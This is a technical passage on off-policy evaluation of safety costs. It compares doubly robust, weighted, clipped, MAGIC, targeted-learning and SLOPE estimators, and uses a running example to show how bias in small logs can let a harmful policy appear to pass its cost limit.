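### Why the gain disappears for rare harms

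Most of these experiments involve quantities that a good model can predict fairly closely, such as the number of steps to a goal. Safety costs, however, are often rare yes-or-no events. The cost term in the variance formula is the same for DR and importance sampling, and when harm is rare it makes up nearly all of the variance, so DR can do little to reduce it.

Suppose that harm has probability $p$ for every action and that there is one decision and one state. Write $W=\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$ for the mean squared importance ratio, which is at least 1. Harm costs 1, so the squared cost equals the cost, and the variance of importance sampling per run is

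$$\mathbb{E}[\rho^2c^2]-p^2=Wp-p^2.$$

With a perfect model, DR has only the cost term left, which is $W$ times the variance of a yes-or-no event:

$$W\,p(1-p)=Wp-Wp^2.$$

The difference is $(W-1)p^2$. As a fraction of the importance sampling variance, the saving is

$$\frac{(W-1)p^2}{Wp-p^2}=p\cdot\frac{W-1}{W-p}.$$

The last factor is at most 1, and it is close to 1 when the policies differ a lot. A perfect model therefore reduces the variance by a fraction of roughly $p$, and never by more than $p$. In the running example, $W$ = 8.11, so at a harm probability of 1% a perfect model reduces the variance by 0.9% and the standard error by less than 0.5%.

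When harm is rare, DR saves only a small share of the runs, even with a perfect cost model. If the harm probability is 1 in 1,000 and an operator wants a standard error of a tenth of that, importance sampling needs about 811,000 logged runs, and DR with a perfect model needs about 700 fewer. DR reduces the variance by 28% in the original example only because harm there is so common. With both of that example's harm probabilities divided by 100, the reduction is 0.27%.

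A model that correctly predicts a 0.1% chance of harm is still off by 0.999 whenever harm occurs. The importance ratio multiplies this error, which is nearly as large as it would be with no prediction.

The $p$ in this calculation is the probability of harm given the model's inputs, which can differ greatly from the overall rate. Suppose the overall rate is again 1%, but harm is certain in 1% of situations and impossible in the rest, whatever the controller does, and the logged state shows which situation it is. A perfect model now predicts every outcome exactly, so the cost term is zero and only the variation between situations remains. With the same two policies, DR reduces the variance by 88%.

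## Rescaling weights and tuning the model to cut variance

Importance ratios multiply the cost model's prediction errors, so the doubly robust (DR) estimator stays noisy when harm is random. An analyst can reduce the noise by rescaling the ratios, capping the largest ones, or fitting the model to lower the estimator's variance. Rescaling and capping introduce bias, and the direction of that bias can determine whether a policy appears to meet its cost limit.

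### The weighted doubly robust estimator

Importance ratios average 1 over many logs, but not necessarily within a single log. In the running example, a log of 1,000 runs contains about 100 fast ones. If it contains 120, the ratios average 1.18 and the DR correction is a fifth too large. Even if fast runs end in harm at exactly the usual rate, the estimate is then 0.308 instead of 0.272. With only 80 fast runs, it is 0.236. The analyst can compute the average ratio from the log and divide the correction by it, which moves the two estimates to 0.275 and 0.267.

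The weighted doubly robust (WDR) estimator of Thomas and Brunskill makes this adjustment separately at every time step. For run $i$ and step $t$, the rescaled weight is

$$w_t^{(i)}=\frac{\rho_{1:t}^{(i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\rho_{1:t}^{(j)}},$$

so the weights at each step sum to one. The estimate is

$$\hat J_{\text{WDR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat V_c(s_1^{(i)})+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}w_t^{(i)}\left[c_t^{(i)}+\gamma\hat V_c(s_{t+1}^{(i)})-\hat Q_c(s_t^{(i)},a_t^{(i)})\right].$$

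Ordinary DR has the same formula with $\rho_{1:t}^{(i)}/n$ in place of $w_t^{(i)}$. If the model always predicts zero, WDR becomes per-step weighted importance sampling, an older method that rescales the ratios and uses no model.

With 1,000 logs, WDR with the wrong cost model (0.10 for fast) has a standard error of 0.0413. Ordinary DR has 0.0446 with the same model and 0.0412 with a perfect one. Weighted importance sampling also has 0.0413, so the model adds almost nothing here. The example has one state and two actions, and nearly all the noise that a model could remove comes from the number of fast runs, which rescaling already corrects. In a problem with many states, the logs can have the right average ratio and still contain too many fast runs in dangerous situations. A model can correct for that imbalance when a single rescaling factor can't.

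### Consistency and the gridworld comparison

WDR is biased, but under mild conditions it is strongly consistent: with probability 1, it converges to the true value as the log grows. Thomas and Brunskill prove this for logs from a single behaviour policy, given overlap and a finite number of steps. For logs from several behaviour policies, their proof requires overlap and a finite ceiling on the cumulative ratios. Such a ceiling always exists when there are finitely many states, actions and steps, so overlap is then enough.

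The proof divides the numerator and denominator of each weight by $n$. The denominator then converges to 1, and the reweighted costs converge to the target policy's expected cost. The model's terms cancel in the limit, as they do on average in ordinary DR, so the estimate converges to the correct value even if the model is wrong. The proof doesn't use the size of the ceiling, which is 59,049 in the five-decision version of the example, so the theorem doesn't show how many runs are enough.

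Thomas and Brunskill tested WDR on a 4 × 4 gridworld with four actions, at most 100 steps, and no randomness in movements or rewards. They compared it with DR, a plain model, and four forms of importance sampling (trajectory-wise and per-step, each with and without rescaling), measuring mean squared error over 128 trials at each log size. In one set of tests, both policies were nearly deterministic and produced long runs, and the model was slightly wrong because it assumed that episodes could last up to 101 steps. WDR's error was at most a tenth of any other method's. When the model had the right limit of 100 steps, it did very well on its own, and DR and WDR matched it because it left no errors to correct.

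With a different pair of policies, where the behaviour policy chose actions uniformly at random, runs were shorter and DR and WDR performed about equally. Both clearly beat all four forms of importance sampling, and with enough data they were slightly better than the plain model. Rescaling therefore helped most when runs were long and the model was slightly wrong. However, the gridworld contains no random harm, which is the main source of noise in the running example.

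In Thomas and Brunskill's experiments, DR and WDR were more accurate when the same runs were used both to fit the model and to compute the correction. They recommend this in practice, although it invalidates their theoretical guarantees. They also built the model so that any action missing from the log in a given state ends the episode. In a safety cost estimate, this would mean that the model predicts no later harm from an untried action.

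### Bias in small logs

Thomas and Brunskill describe WDR's bias as predictable. With a single run, they write, WDR is an unbiased estimate of the behaviour policy's value, and its average moves towards the target policy's value as runs accumulate. The statement about a single run holds for weighted importance sampling but not, in general, for WDR. With one run every weight equals 1, and the estimate is

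$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\left[c_t-\left(\hat Q_c(s_t,a_t)-\hat V_c(s_t)\right)\right].$$

The costs do average to the behaviour policy's expected cost, but the claim also requires the inner bracket to average zero. It doesn't, because the behaviour policy chose $a_t$, while $\hat V_c$ averages over the target policy's choices. In the running example, the behaviour policy's expected cost is 0.048, and the model predicts an average of 0.028 for the behaviour policy's actions and 0.092 for the target policy's. The expected WDR estimate from one run is therefore 0.048 + 0.092 − 0.028 = 0.112, which is neither policy's true cost.

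| Logged runs | Chance that the log has no fast run | Average estimate, weighted importance sampling | Average estimate, WDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.048 | 0.112 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.188 | 0.212 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.265 | 0.267 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.2718 | 0.2718 |

The true cost is 0.272, so every average in the table is too low. For larger logs of one-step decisions, a standard approximation for ratios of averages gives the bias as

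$$-\frac1n\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi\!\left(\rho,\;c-\hat c(s,a)\right),$$

where the covariance is over the target policy's actions. In the example this equals −0.16/$n$. The bias is negative when the model most underestimates the cost of actions with large ratios, which are the actions that the behaviour policy avoids. A cautious behaviour policy avoids actions because they are dangerous, and a model with few examples of them tends to predict costs close to the milder average of the log. Weighted importance sampling predicts zero for everything, so it underestimates the dangerous actions most. If the model predicted 0.40 for fast instead of 0.10, the bias would be +0.08/$n$.

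With 1,000 one-step runs, this bias is about 250 times smaller than the standard error. The bias is larger with ten runs, but noise is still the bigger problem. Nearly three quarters of ten-run logs contain no harmful fast run, and for almost all of those logs DR and WDR both give estimates below the limit of 0.20.

The effective sample size of a log, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, shrinks quickly as runs get longer. It is the number of equally weighted runs that would give about the same precision, and it is roughly $n$ divided by the mean squared cumulative ratio. In the example, that mean is 8.11 for one decision and is multiplied by 8.11 with each further decision, so a thousand logged runs have an effective sample size of about 123 at the first step, 15 at the second and 2 at the third. At the fifth step, about 63% of logs of this size contain no run with more than three fast decisions. In those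 logs, the rescaled weights give fast actions at most 60% of the total on average, although the target policy goes fast 90% of the time. WDR's estimate for the fifth decision then averages at most 0.212, while the true value is 0.272.

Published comparisons show the same tradeoff between variance and bias. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) reports that, for a DR estimator on rankings of length 14, rescaling reduced variance from 128 to 5.6 and mean squared error from 128 to 6.6, but raised squared bias from 0.25 to 1.02. In another condition, with 32,000 logged examples, the error fell by only 8%. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) found much larger gains on four tasks in MetaWorld, a suite of simulated robot-arm problems, where rescaling reduced mean squared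 error by factors of about 700 to 2,300.

The denominators of the MetaWorld ratios were estimated, and rescaling can partly correct errors in them. If the analyst estimates the behaviour policy's probability of going fast as 0.15 instead of 0.10, the ratios average about 0.71 instead of 1. Ordinary DR then averages 0.212, while WDR divides by the 0.71 and converges to 0.262, which still has some error however large the log is. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) states that the bias of weighted importance sampling vanishes if there is overlap and the model of the behaviour policy is correct.

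Thomas and Brunskill accept the bias because they want the lowest mean squared error, but they acknowledge that unbiasedness can be particularly important for confidence bounds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls WDR useful for point estimates but notes that rescaling changes the "score", the per-run quantity that ordinary DR averages. An operator who needs an upper bound on cost therefore cannot assume that a guarantee proved for DR also holds for WDR.

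### Fitting the model to minimise variance

An analyst can also keep the ratios unchanged and fit the model differently. When DR is unbiased, the model affects only its variance, which ordinary regression on the logged actions does not minimise.

Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, choose the model's parameters to minimise the variance of DR itself. They call the result the more robust doubly robust (MRDR) estimator. In a given state, the part of the variance that depends on the model is

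$$\sum_a\frac{\pi(a|s)^2}{\pi_b(a|s)}\Delta(s,a)^2-\Big(\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Delta(s,a)\Big)^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the model's error. Nobody knows $\Delta$, because it contains the true mean cost, so the analyst cannot minimise this expression directly. Farajtabar and colleagues expand the squares. Some of the resulting terms contain only the model's predictions, and others contain a prediction multiplied by the true cost, which reweighted logged costs can estimate. The remaining terms do not involve the model and can be dropped.

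The result is simplest when the target policy always takes one particular action $\pi(s)$ in each state. The fit is then a weighted regression on the logged decisions that match the target policy's choice:

$$\min_\beta\;\frac1n\sum_{i:\,a^{(i)}=\pi(s^{(i)})}\frac{1-\pi_b(a^{(i)}|s^{(i)})}{\pi_b(a^{(i)}|s^{(i)})^2}\left(c^{(i)}-\hat c_\beta(s^{(i)},a^{(i)})\right)^2,$$

where $\beta$ stands for the model's parameters. Reweighting the regression to match the target policy would give each decision a weight of $1/\pi_b$. An action with behaviour probability 0.1 would then count nine times as much as one with probability 0.9. Under MRDR it counts 729 times as much. The model concentrates its accuracy on actions that the target policy takes and the behaviour policy rarely took, because large ratios magnify its errors there.

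Suppose the model in the running example can predict only a single number for both actions. Ordinary regression gives the log's average cost, 0.048, and a DR standard error of 0.0465 at 1,000 logs. MRDR gives 0.3035, which minimises the variance and lowers the standard error to 0.0412, as low as with a perfect model. As a forecast of harm from going slow, 0.3035 is too high by a factor of 15. This error has little effect on the DR estimate because slow runs have a ratio of only 0.111. The remaining variance is cost noise, so MRDR, like a perfect model, helps little when harm is rare and hard to predict.

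For longer runs, the regression target at each step is the importance-weighted total of the costs from that step onwards. The regression weight for step $t$ is the one-step weight multiplied by $\gamma^{2(t-1)}\rho_{1:t-1}^2$. The analyst fits the cost-to-go function on one set of runs and uses it in the DR formula on another. The squared cumulative ratio is a practical weakness because one or two runs could determine the whole fit. In the example, the squared ratio is about 43 million after four fast decisions.

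Farajtabar and colleagues show that MRDR is strongly consistent and has asymptotically minimal variance among estimators that are unbiased, consistent and asymptotically normal. In their one-step experiments on classification datasets, MRDR usually beat DR, with larger gains when the policies differed more. On a dataset of handwritten digits with a uniformly random behaviour policy, the root mean squared error fell from 0.0314 with DR to 0.0138 with MRDR. On a vehicle dataset where the two policies were similar, it fell only from 0.0217 to 0.0202.

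The gains were smaller in sequential problems. In Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, mean squared error fell by 22% with 32 runs used for the correction and by 7% with 512. In the 4 × 4 gridworld, the reductions ranged from 2% to 20%. Results in Mountain Car were less consistent. MRDR was slightly worse than DR with 1,024 runs but 21% better with 2,048. Plain importance sampling also beat DR with 2,048 runs.

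A later comparison was less favourable to MRDR. *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues, 2019) tested several ways of fitting a linear model in 108 one-step conditions built from nine classification datasets. For ordinary DR, the MRDR fit was statistically as good as the best alternative in 65 conditions, compared with 90 for a regression weighted by the plain importance ratio and 86 for an unweighted one. The MRDR fit was never the single best choice, and it did worse than the simpler fits when the target policy was deterministic. The theoretical optimum assumes that the analyst can find the variance-minimising model, but steep weights make that model harder to estimate from a limited log. This may explain the results, although Su and colleagues did not test the explanation.

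### Clipping and shrinking the ratios

Clipping replaces every importance ratio above a chosen level $\lambda$ with $\lambda$ itself. Su and colleagues study it within DR, together with a smoother alternative that they call optimistic shrinkage:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{clip}}=\min(\lambda,\rho),\qquad \hat\rho_{\text{shrink}}=\frac{\lambda\rho}{\rho^2+\lambda}.$$

Both formulas reduce to the direct method at $\lambda=0$ and approach ordinary DR as $\lambda$ grows. Su and colleagues derive each by minimising an upper bound on mean squared error. They call clipping "pessimistic" because its bound assumes nothing about the model's accuracy, not because it is cautious about cost.

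The bias of either method is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[(\hat\rho-\rho)\left(c-\hat c(s,a)\right)\right].$$

Suppose the analyst clips the ratio for fast runs from 9 to 5. A tenth of the logged runs are fast, and the model underestimates their cost by 0.20, so the bias is 0.1 × (5 − 9) × 0.20 = −0.08. The DR average falls from 0.272 to 0.192, below the limit of 0.20. Clipping also reduces the standard error at 1,000 logs from 0.0446 to 0.0248, so the estimates cluster more tightly around the wrong value. About 63% of them fall below the limit, compared with 5% without clipping, and the proportion rises towards 100% as the log grows.

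Clipping moves the DR estimate towards the direct method's estimate, so the sign of the bias depends on the model. If the model predicted 0.50 for fast, the direct method would give 0.452 and clipped DR would average 0.352, which is still too high because clipped DR removes only part of the model's overestimate. Ordinary DR would remove all of it on average. Clipped importance sampling uses no model and can only underestimate cost, because it reduces the weight on costs that are never negative. It averages 0.152 in the example.

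Shrinkage reduces very large ratios more than clipping does. With $\lambda$ = 100, it turns a ratio of 9 into about 5 but a ratio of 90 into 1.1. If the behaviour policy went fast only 1% of the time, each fast run would have a ratio of 90. Shrinkage would then nearly eliminate the correction from the runs that show the model is wrong. The average estimate would be 0.094, compared with 0.092 for the model alone.

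Su and colleagues choose $\lambda$ from the data by minimising an estimate of squared bias plus variance. They prove that, for large logs, the chosen estimator's mean squared error is at most slightly above that of the best unbiased candidate. Their criterion ignores the sign of the bias. In the running example, an analyst who knew every probability and wanted the lowest mean squared error from 50 logs would clip at about 4, which gives an average estimate of 0.173. With 1,000 logs, the best level is about 8.5 and the average estimate is 0.262. With fewer than roughly 90 logs, the clipping level with the lowest mean squared error puts the average estimate below the cost limit.

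Su and colleagues' preferred version had lower squared error than the direct method, ordinary DR and a rescaled DR in most of the 108 conditions. This version chooses between clipping and shrinkage as well as setting $\lambda$. Clipping tended to do better than shrinkage with a fitted model, and shrinkage did better with no model. A variant that added a safety margin to the estimated bias was the most accurate when outcomes were deterministic, but it became much less accurate when they were random, as harm usually is.

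## Blending model-based and reweighted estimates: MAGIC and its successors

Clipping pulls a doubly robust estimate towards the model by capping the largest ratios. An analyst can also reweight only the first few steps of each run, where the ratios are still moderate, and let the model predict the remaining cost. Thomas and Brunskill's MAGIC (model and guided importance sampling combining) averages several estimates of this kind, each switching to the model at a different step, with weights that minimise an estimate of mean squared error. Those weights depend on how wrong the model appears to be, and a small log may contain little evidence of that.

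### Partial estimates

In its simplest form, a partial estimate adds up the reweighted costs to step $j$ and then the model's prediction of everything after it:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{j}\gamma^{t-1}w_t^{(i)}c_t^{(i)}+\gamma^{j}w_j^{(i)}\hat V_c(s_{j+1}^{(i)})\right].$$

The weights $w_t^{(i)}$ are the rescaled ones from the weighted doubly robust (WDR) estimator. The model's term has weights too, because the logged runs reach state $s_{j+1}$ as often as the behaviour policy does, and the target policy may reach it more or less often. Thomas and Brunskill reduce the noise by subtracting the model's earlier predictions, as in the doubly robust (DR) estimator. The result is

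$$g^{(j)}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat V_c(s_1^{(i)})+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{j}\gamma^{t-1}w_t^{(i)}\left[c_t^{(i)}+\gamma\hat V_c(s_{t+1}^{(i)})-\hat Q_c(s_t^{(i)},a_t^{(i)})\right].$$

This is the WDR formula with the second sum stopped at step $j$. It equals the direct method at $j=0$ and WDR at $j=H$. Increasing $j$ generally reduces bias and increases variance.

The bias has a simple form in large logs. The model's predictions for the first $j$ steps cancel on average, which leaves

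$$\gamma^{j}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\hat V_c(s_{j+1})-V_c(s_{j+1})\right].$$

A partial estimate is therefore accurate if the model is right about the later part of the run, even if it is wrong about the beginning. If the model misses harm that happens late, only the longest partial estimates correct the error, and those have the largest ratios.

Suppose the controller in the running example makes five decisions, with undiscounted costs and a limit of 1.00, or 0.20 per decision. The cost model still predicts 0.10 for fast, but the true cost is 0.30. In large logs, the partial estimates for $j$ = 0 to 5 average 0.46, 0.64, 0.82, 1.00, 1.18 and 1.36. The last average is the true cost of the policy, and only the last two exceed the limit. A log of a thousand runs has an effective sample size of about 2 by the third decision, so the two estimates that would lead to rejecting the policy are also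 by far the noisiest.

### How MAGIC sets the weights

The analyst first chooses a set of candidate lengths, which should include 0 and $H$. Thomas and Brunskill used every possible length in their experiments. The corresponding partial estimates form a vector $\mathbf g$. MAGIC returns a weighted average $\mathbf x^\top\mathbf g$, where the weights $\mathbf x$ lie in the simplex, meaning that they are non-negative and sum to one. This keeps the blend between the lowest and highest partial estimates.

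If $\Omega$ is the covariance matrix of the candidates and $\mathbf b$ is the vector of their biases, the mean squared error of the blend is $\mathbf x^\top\Omega\,\mathbf x+(\mathbf x^\top\mathbf b)^2$. MAGIC replaces both unknowns with estimates and solves the quadratic programme

$$\hat{\mathbf x}=\arg\min_{\mathbf x}\;\mathbf x^\top\left[\hat\Omega+\hat{\mathbf b}\hat{\mathbf b}^\top\right]\mathbf x .$$

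The off-diagonal entries matter because averaging two candidates whose errors move together gives little benefit, and a candidate that is too high can offset one that is too low.

Each $g^{(j)}$ is a sum of one term per run, so the spread of these terms within the log gives the covariance estimate. The terms are not quite independent, because every rescaled weight has the same denominator. Thomas and Brunskill ignore this dependence. They report that a bootstrap, which recomputes the estimates on many random resamples of the log, performed similarly but required much more computation.

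Bias is harder to estimate because it is the distance from the unknown true cost. Thomas and Brunskill rule out two obvious substitutes. Using the direct method's estimate as the truth would assume that the model has no bias. Using the WDR estimate would mistake WDR's noise for bias in the other candidates. Their solution is to put a confidence interval around WDR and measure how far each candidate lies outside it:

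$$\hat b_j=\operatorname{dist}\left(g^{(j)},\ \mathrm{CI}\big(g^{(H)}\big)\right).$$

A candidate inside the interval has an estimated bias of zero. In their experiments the interval came from 200 bootstrap resamples.

Thomas and Brunskill prove that MAGIC is strongly consistent, given overlap, a finite ceiling on the cumulative ratios, and WDR among the candidates. The best weights do at least as well as putting all the weight on WDR, whose error vanishes as the log grows. The interval around WDR also shrinks to the true cost, so the estimated biases become correct and MAGIC's weights become as good as the best ones. Like the theorem for WDR, this one doesn't establish how many runs are enough. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that MAGIC accepts bias in finite samples, and that its data-dependent mixture changes the score, as WDR's rescaling does.

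### ModelFail, ModelWin and Hybrid

Thomas and Brunskill constructed three small problems to test when each kind of estimator works. In ModelFail, the controller's first action leads to an upper or a lower state, and the next step then gives a reward of +1 or −1 whatever the controller does. The controller's observations do not distinguish the two states, and neither does the model. The model therefore includes no effect of actions and predicts the same positive return for every policy. The behaviour policy chooses the good action 88% of the time and the target policy 12% of the time, so the target policy's true return is about −0.76. If the reward of −1 represented a harm, relying on this model would mean approving a harmful policy because the logged data came from a good one.

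In ModelFail, the model's error levelled off above zero as the amount of data grew. MAGIC's error was close to WDR's, and for most log sizes both had mean squared errors at least ten times lower than those of the model and ordinary DR.

ModelWin favours the model. The controller sees the true state, and the model can represent the problem exactly, but transitions are random. One action has a 60% chance of reaching a state with reward +1 and the other has a 40% chance; otherwise the reward is −1. The two policies choose between the actions in opposite proportions, about 73% to 27%, and make ten such choices in a 20-step run. The cumulative ratio can therefore reach about 22,000, and it multiplies random rewards that even a perfect model cannot predict. The plain model's error was about a tenth of WDR's. MAGIC's error stayed close to the model's, but the gap widened slightly as the log grew,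 which Thomas and Brunskill attribute to errors in MAGIC's estimates of bias and covariance.

The Hybrid problem starts as ModelFail and continues as ModelWin. It imitates a robot that is unsure of its position at first and locates itself as it moves. MAGIC clearly beat both the model and WDR here. Its error was also about a tenth of MAGIC-B's, a two-point version that can mix only the direct method and WDR. Any weight on the direct method brings in the model's mistake about the first two steps, and any weight on WDR brings in the large ratios of the later steps. The partial estimate with $j=2$ avoids both problems, but MAGIC-B doesn't include it.

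This result depends on the order of the two parts. If ModelWin came first and ModelFail second, the model would be wrong about the last steps, and every candidate that switched to the model before the end would have the model's full bias. The Hybrid results therefore support MAGIC when uncertainty clears up during a run, but they are weaker evidence for using it when harms build up slowly or come at the end.

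### Testing the bias estimate

Thomas and Brunskill state that their bias estimate starts too small and becomes correct as the log grows. They call this conservative, since variance is usually the main source of error in small logs. For a safety cost, it is the opposite of conservative if the model underestimates harm, because underestimating the bias gives that model more weight.

How much more depends on the interval. The paper describes it in three ways, so an analyst implementing MAGIC has to choose one. The main text refers to a "10% confidence interval", but the formula, by the paper's own notation, specifies a 50% interval. The appendix pseudocode takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the bootstrap estimates, which is a 90% interval.

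The running example shows what this choice does. With one decision there are only two candidates, the direct method and WDR. The direct method's estimate is 0.092, with a bias of −0.18 and no variance. WDR's bias is negligible at these log sizes, and its variance $V$ is about 1.70 divided by the number of logs. If the direct method gets weight $x$, the estimated squared error is $(1-x)^2V+x^2\hat b^2$, which is smallest at

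$$x=\frac{V}{V+\hat b^2}.$$

The table assumes that WDR happens to return exactly the true cost, 0.272, so that the interval is centred on the truth.

| Source of the bias estimate | Estimated bias, 100 logs | Weight on the model, 100 logs | Blend, 100 logs | Blend, 1,000 logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True bias | 0.180 | 0.34 | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Distance from 10% interval | 0.164 | 0.39 | 0.202 | 0.262 |
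| Distance from 50% interval | 0.092 | 0.67 | 0.152 | 0.260 |
| Distance from 90% interval | 0 | 1.00 | 0.092 | 0.250 |

With 100 logs, a blend computed from the true bias would be above the limit of 0.20, and the operator would correctly reject the policy. With the 50% interval, MAGIC gives two thirds of the weight to the wrong model, and the policy passes. The 90% interval is wide enough to contain the model's estimate, so MAGIC estimates the model's bias as zero and gives WDR no weight. With 1,000 logs, all four blends are above the limit. The blend crosses the limit at about 190 logs with the 50% interval and about 430 with the 90% interval.

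Even if the bias were known exactly, the weights that minimise mean squared error would give a blend under the limit when there are fewer than about 79 logs. MAGIC's covariance estimate makes the problem slightly worse because it does not account for the shared denominator. In this example, it overstates WDR's variance, which raises the model's weight at 100 logs from 0.67 to 0.70.

In practice the interval is centred on the WDR estimate, which varies from log to log. Suppose a log of 100 runs contains ten fast ones, of which two end in harm instead of the expected three, and two of the 90 slow runs end in harm. WDR then gives 0.182. The model's estimate of 0.092 lies only 0.013 outside the 50% interval, so MAGIC gives the model 99% of the weight and returns 0.093. The policy would also have passed on WDR alone, but with an estimate close enough to the limit to make an operator cautious,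 whereas MAGIC's estimate is less than half the limit. Among logs with ten fast runs, 38% have two or fewer fast runs that end in harm.

The weights and the estimates come from the same log, so their errors are correlated. When the WDR estimate is low by chance, it is closer to a model estimate that is also too low, which makes the model appear accurate. With 1,000 logs and the 50% interval, MAGIC's estimate falls below the limit about 10% of the time under a normal approximation, compared with 4% for WDR alone.

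In their section on future work, Thomas and Brunskill point to another weakness. If the average importance ratio in a log is close to zero, importance sampling is very noisy, but the sample covariance doesn't show it. A log of ten slow runs without harm is an extreme case. WDR returns 0.072 for it, and every bootstrap resample gives the same number, so the estimated variance is zero. MAGIC then gives WDR all the weight, although the log contains no information about going fast.

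### Regularised targeted learning

*More Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation through Regularized Targeted Learning* (Bibaut, Malenica and colleagues, 2019) keeps MAGIC's method of blending but replaces the estimates it blends. DR adds a correction to the cost model's output, whereas targeted learning, a method from causal statistics, corrects the model itself and then computes the estimate from the corrected model.

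Scale costs so that every cost-to-go lies between 0 and 1, and let $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ be the logistic function. At each step, the method shifts all of the model's predictions by one number $\epsilon$ on the log-odds scale:

$$\hat Q_c^{\epsilon}(s,a)=\sigma\left(\sigma^{-1}\big(\hat Q_c(s,a)\big)+\epsilon\right).$$

The analyst fits $\epsilon$ by logistic regression on runs not used to fit the original model, with the cumulative ratios as regression weights. The regression target is the observed cost plus the corrected model's prediction for the next state, so the procedure works backwards from the last step. The estimate is the corrected prediction at the starting state. At the best $\epsilon$, the importance-weighted errors sum to zero, so the corrected model already includes the correction that DR would add.

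In the running example, a large log gives $\epsilon\approx1.32$. The prediction for fast rises from 0.10 to 0.294, and the prediction for slow rises from 0.02 to 0.071. The second change is a mistake because the original prediction for slow was right. But the corrected model's average over the target policy's actions is 0.272, the true cost. Shifting on the log-odds scale also keeps predictions between 0 and 1, which DR does not guarantee. DR gave −0.018 for the log of 50 runs with six fast ones and no harm. The targeted estimate for that log is practically zero, which is a possible cost but still far from the true one.

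Bibaut and colleagues prove that the bias of this basic estimator shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$ if costs and cumulative ratios are bounded and the initial model converges to some limit as data accumulate. The initial model doesn't have to be correct, but if it is, the estimator also reaches the lowest variance possible in large logs, as DR does.

They then add three ways to reduce variance in smaller logs. Softening raises every ratio to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 before rescaling. A partial horizon leaves the model uncorrected after a chosen step. A penalty of $\lambda|\epsilon|$ discourages large shifts. All three weaken the evidence against the original model. With $\alpha=0.5$, the average estimate in the running example is 0.240, which still exceeds the limit, whereas WDR softened by the same amount averages 0.192. Targeted learning does better here because the shift it learns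 from all runs also raises the prediction for fast. With $\alpha=0$, which ignores the ratios, its average is 0.152. If $\lambda$ is 0.18 or more, the penalty makes the best shift zero and the estimate returns to 0.092.

The final estimator, RLTMLE, blends versions with different amounts of regularisation. Like MAGIC, it estimates each version's bias as the distance from a bootstrap interval, here built around the unregularised version. A wrong model can therefore gain too much weight when the log is small, as in MAGIC.

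Bibaut and colleagues compared RLTMLE with WDR and MAGIC in ModelFail, ModelWin and the 4 × 4 gridworld, using logs of 100 to 1,000 runs (up to 10,000 in ModelWin). They added a small random error to the model, and in ModelWin they repeated the test with an error ten times larger. RLTMLE with all three forms of regularisation had the lowest mean squared error throughout. Softening the weights also greatly improved WDR, so part of the improvement did not depend on targeted learning. The added errors came from a normal distribution centred on zero, so they were as likely to raise a prediction as to lower it. Apart from ModelFail, these tests did not examine a model that is consistently too optimistic about the actions the target policy prefers.

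### SLOPE: selecting one estimate by its interval

An analyst can also select a single estimator instead of averaging several. *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy, 2020) explains that cross-validation, which compares each candidate's predictions with held-out outcomes, fails here because measuring an estimator's error requires the target policy's value, which is the quantity being estimated. The paper's method, SLOPE, uses only variances, which are much easier to estimate than biases.

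The analyst orders the candidates from least to most biased. For partial estimates, this means starting with the one that reweights every step and ending with the pure model. Each candidate $\hat\theta_i$ gets an interval

$$I(i)=\left[\hat\theta_i-2\,\mathrm{CNF}(i),\ \hat\theta_i+2\,\mathrm{CNF}(i)\right],$$

where $\mathrm{CNF}(i)$ bounds, with high probability, how far the candidate strays from its own average. SLOPE moves down the list for as long as all the intervals so far have at least one point in common, and it returns the last candidate before this fails. While a common point exists, the data are consistent with every candidate so far being unbiased, and the latest one has the least variance. Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy describe this as an optimistic view of the bias.

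They prove that, with high probability,

$$\left|\hat\theta_{\hat i}-J_c\right|\le 6\left(1+\kappa^{-1}\right)\min_i\left\{B(i)+\mathrm{CNF}(i)\right\},$$

where $\hat i$ is the selected candidate, $B(i)$ is any valid bound on bias that grows along the list, and $\kappa$ limits how sharply $\mathrm{CNF}$ can fall from one candidate to the next. The proof looks at the last candidate whose bias bound is no larger than its $\mathrm{CNF}$. The true cost lies inside its interval and all earlier ones, so SLOPE gets at least that far. Anything selected later must have an interval that overlaps this candidate's, which limits how far away it can be. MAGIC has no comparable guarantee for finite logs. For partial estimates, however, $\kappa^{-1}$ is one plus the discounted maximum importance ratio. In the running example, where that ratio is 9, the multiplier is close to 66 with little discounting.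 An error bound of that size cannot tell an operator whether 0.272 is above or below 0.20.

Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy compared SLOPE with the direct method, WDR and MAGIC in 106 conditions built from four simulated environments. SLOPE was significantly more accurate than MAGIC in 25% of them and significantly less accurate in 16%. WDR was the worst method overall because of its variance. In the Hybrid problem with 500 runs, SLOPE selected the ideal switching point (after two steps) in 90% of repetitions and beat MAGIC by a wide margin.

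These experiments set $\mathrm{CNF}$ to twice the estimated standard deviation, so each interval extends four standard errors either way. In the running example, WDR has a standard error of 0.131 at 100 logs, which makes its interval more than one unit wide. The model's estimate of 0.092 falls inside that interval in nearly every log, so SLOPE returns 0.092 and the policy passes. At 1,000 logs, the interval around an average WDR estimate runs from 0.107 to 0.437, which just excludes the model's estimate. When the WDR estimate is somewhat lower than average, though, the interval includes the model's estimate again. Under a normal approximation this happens in about a third of logs, and SLOPE then passes a policy that WDR alone would pass only 4% of the time.

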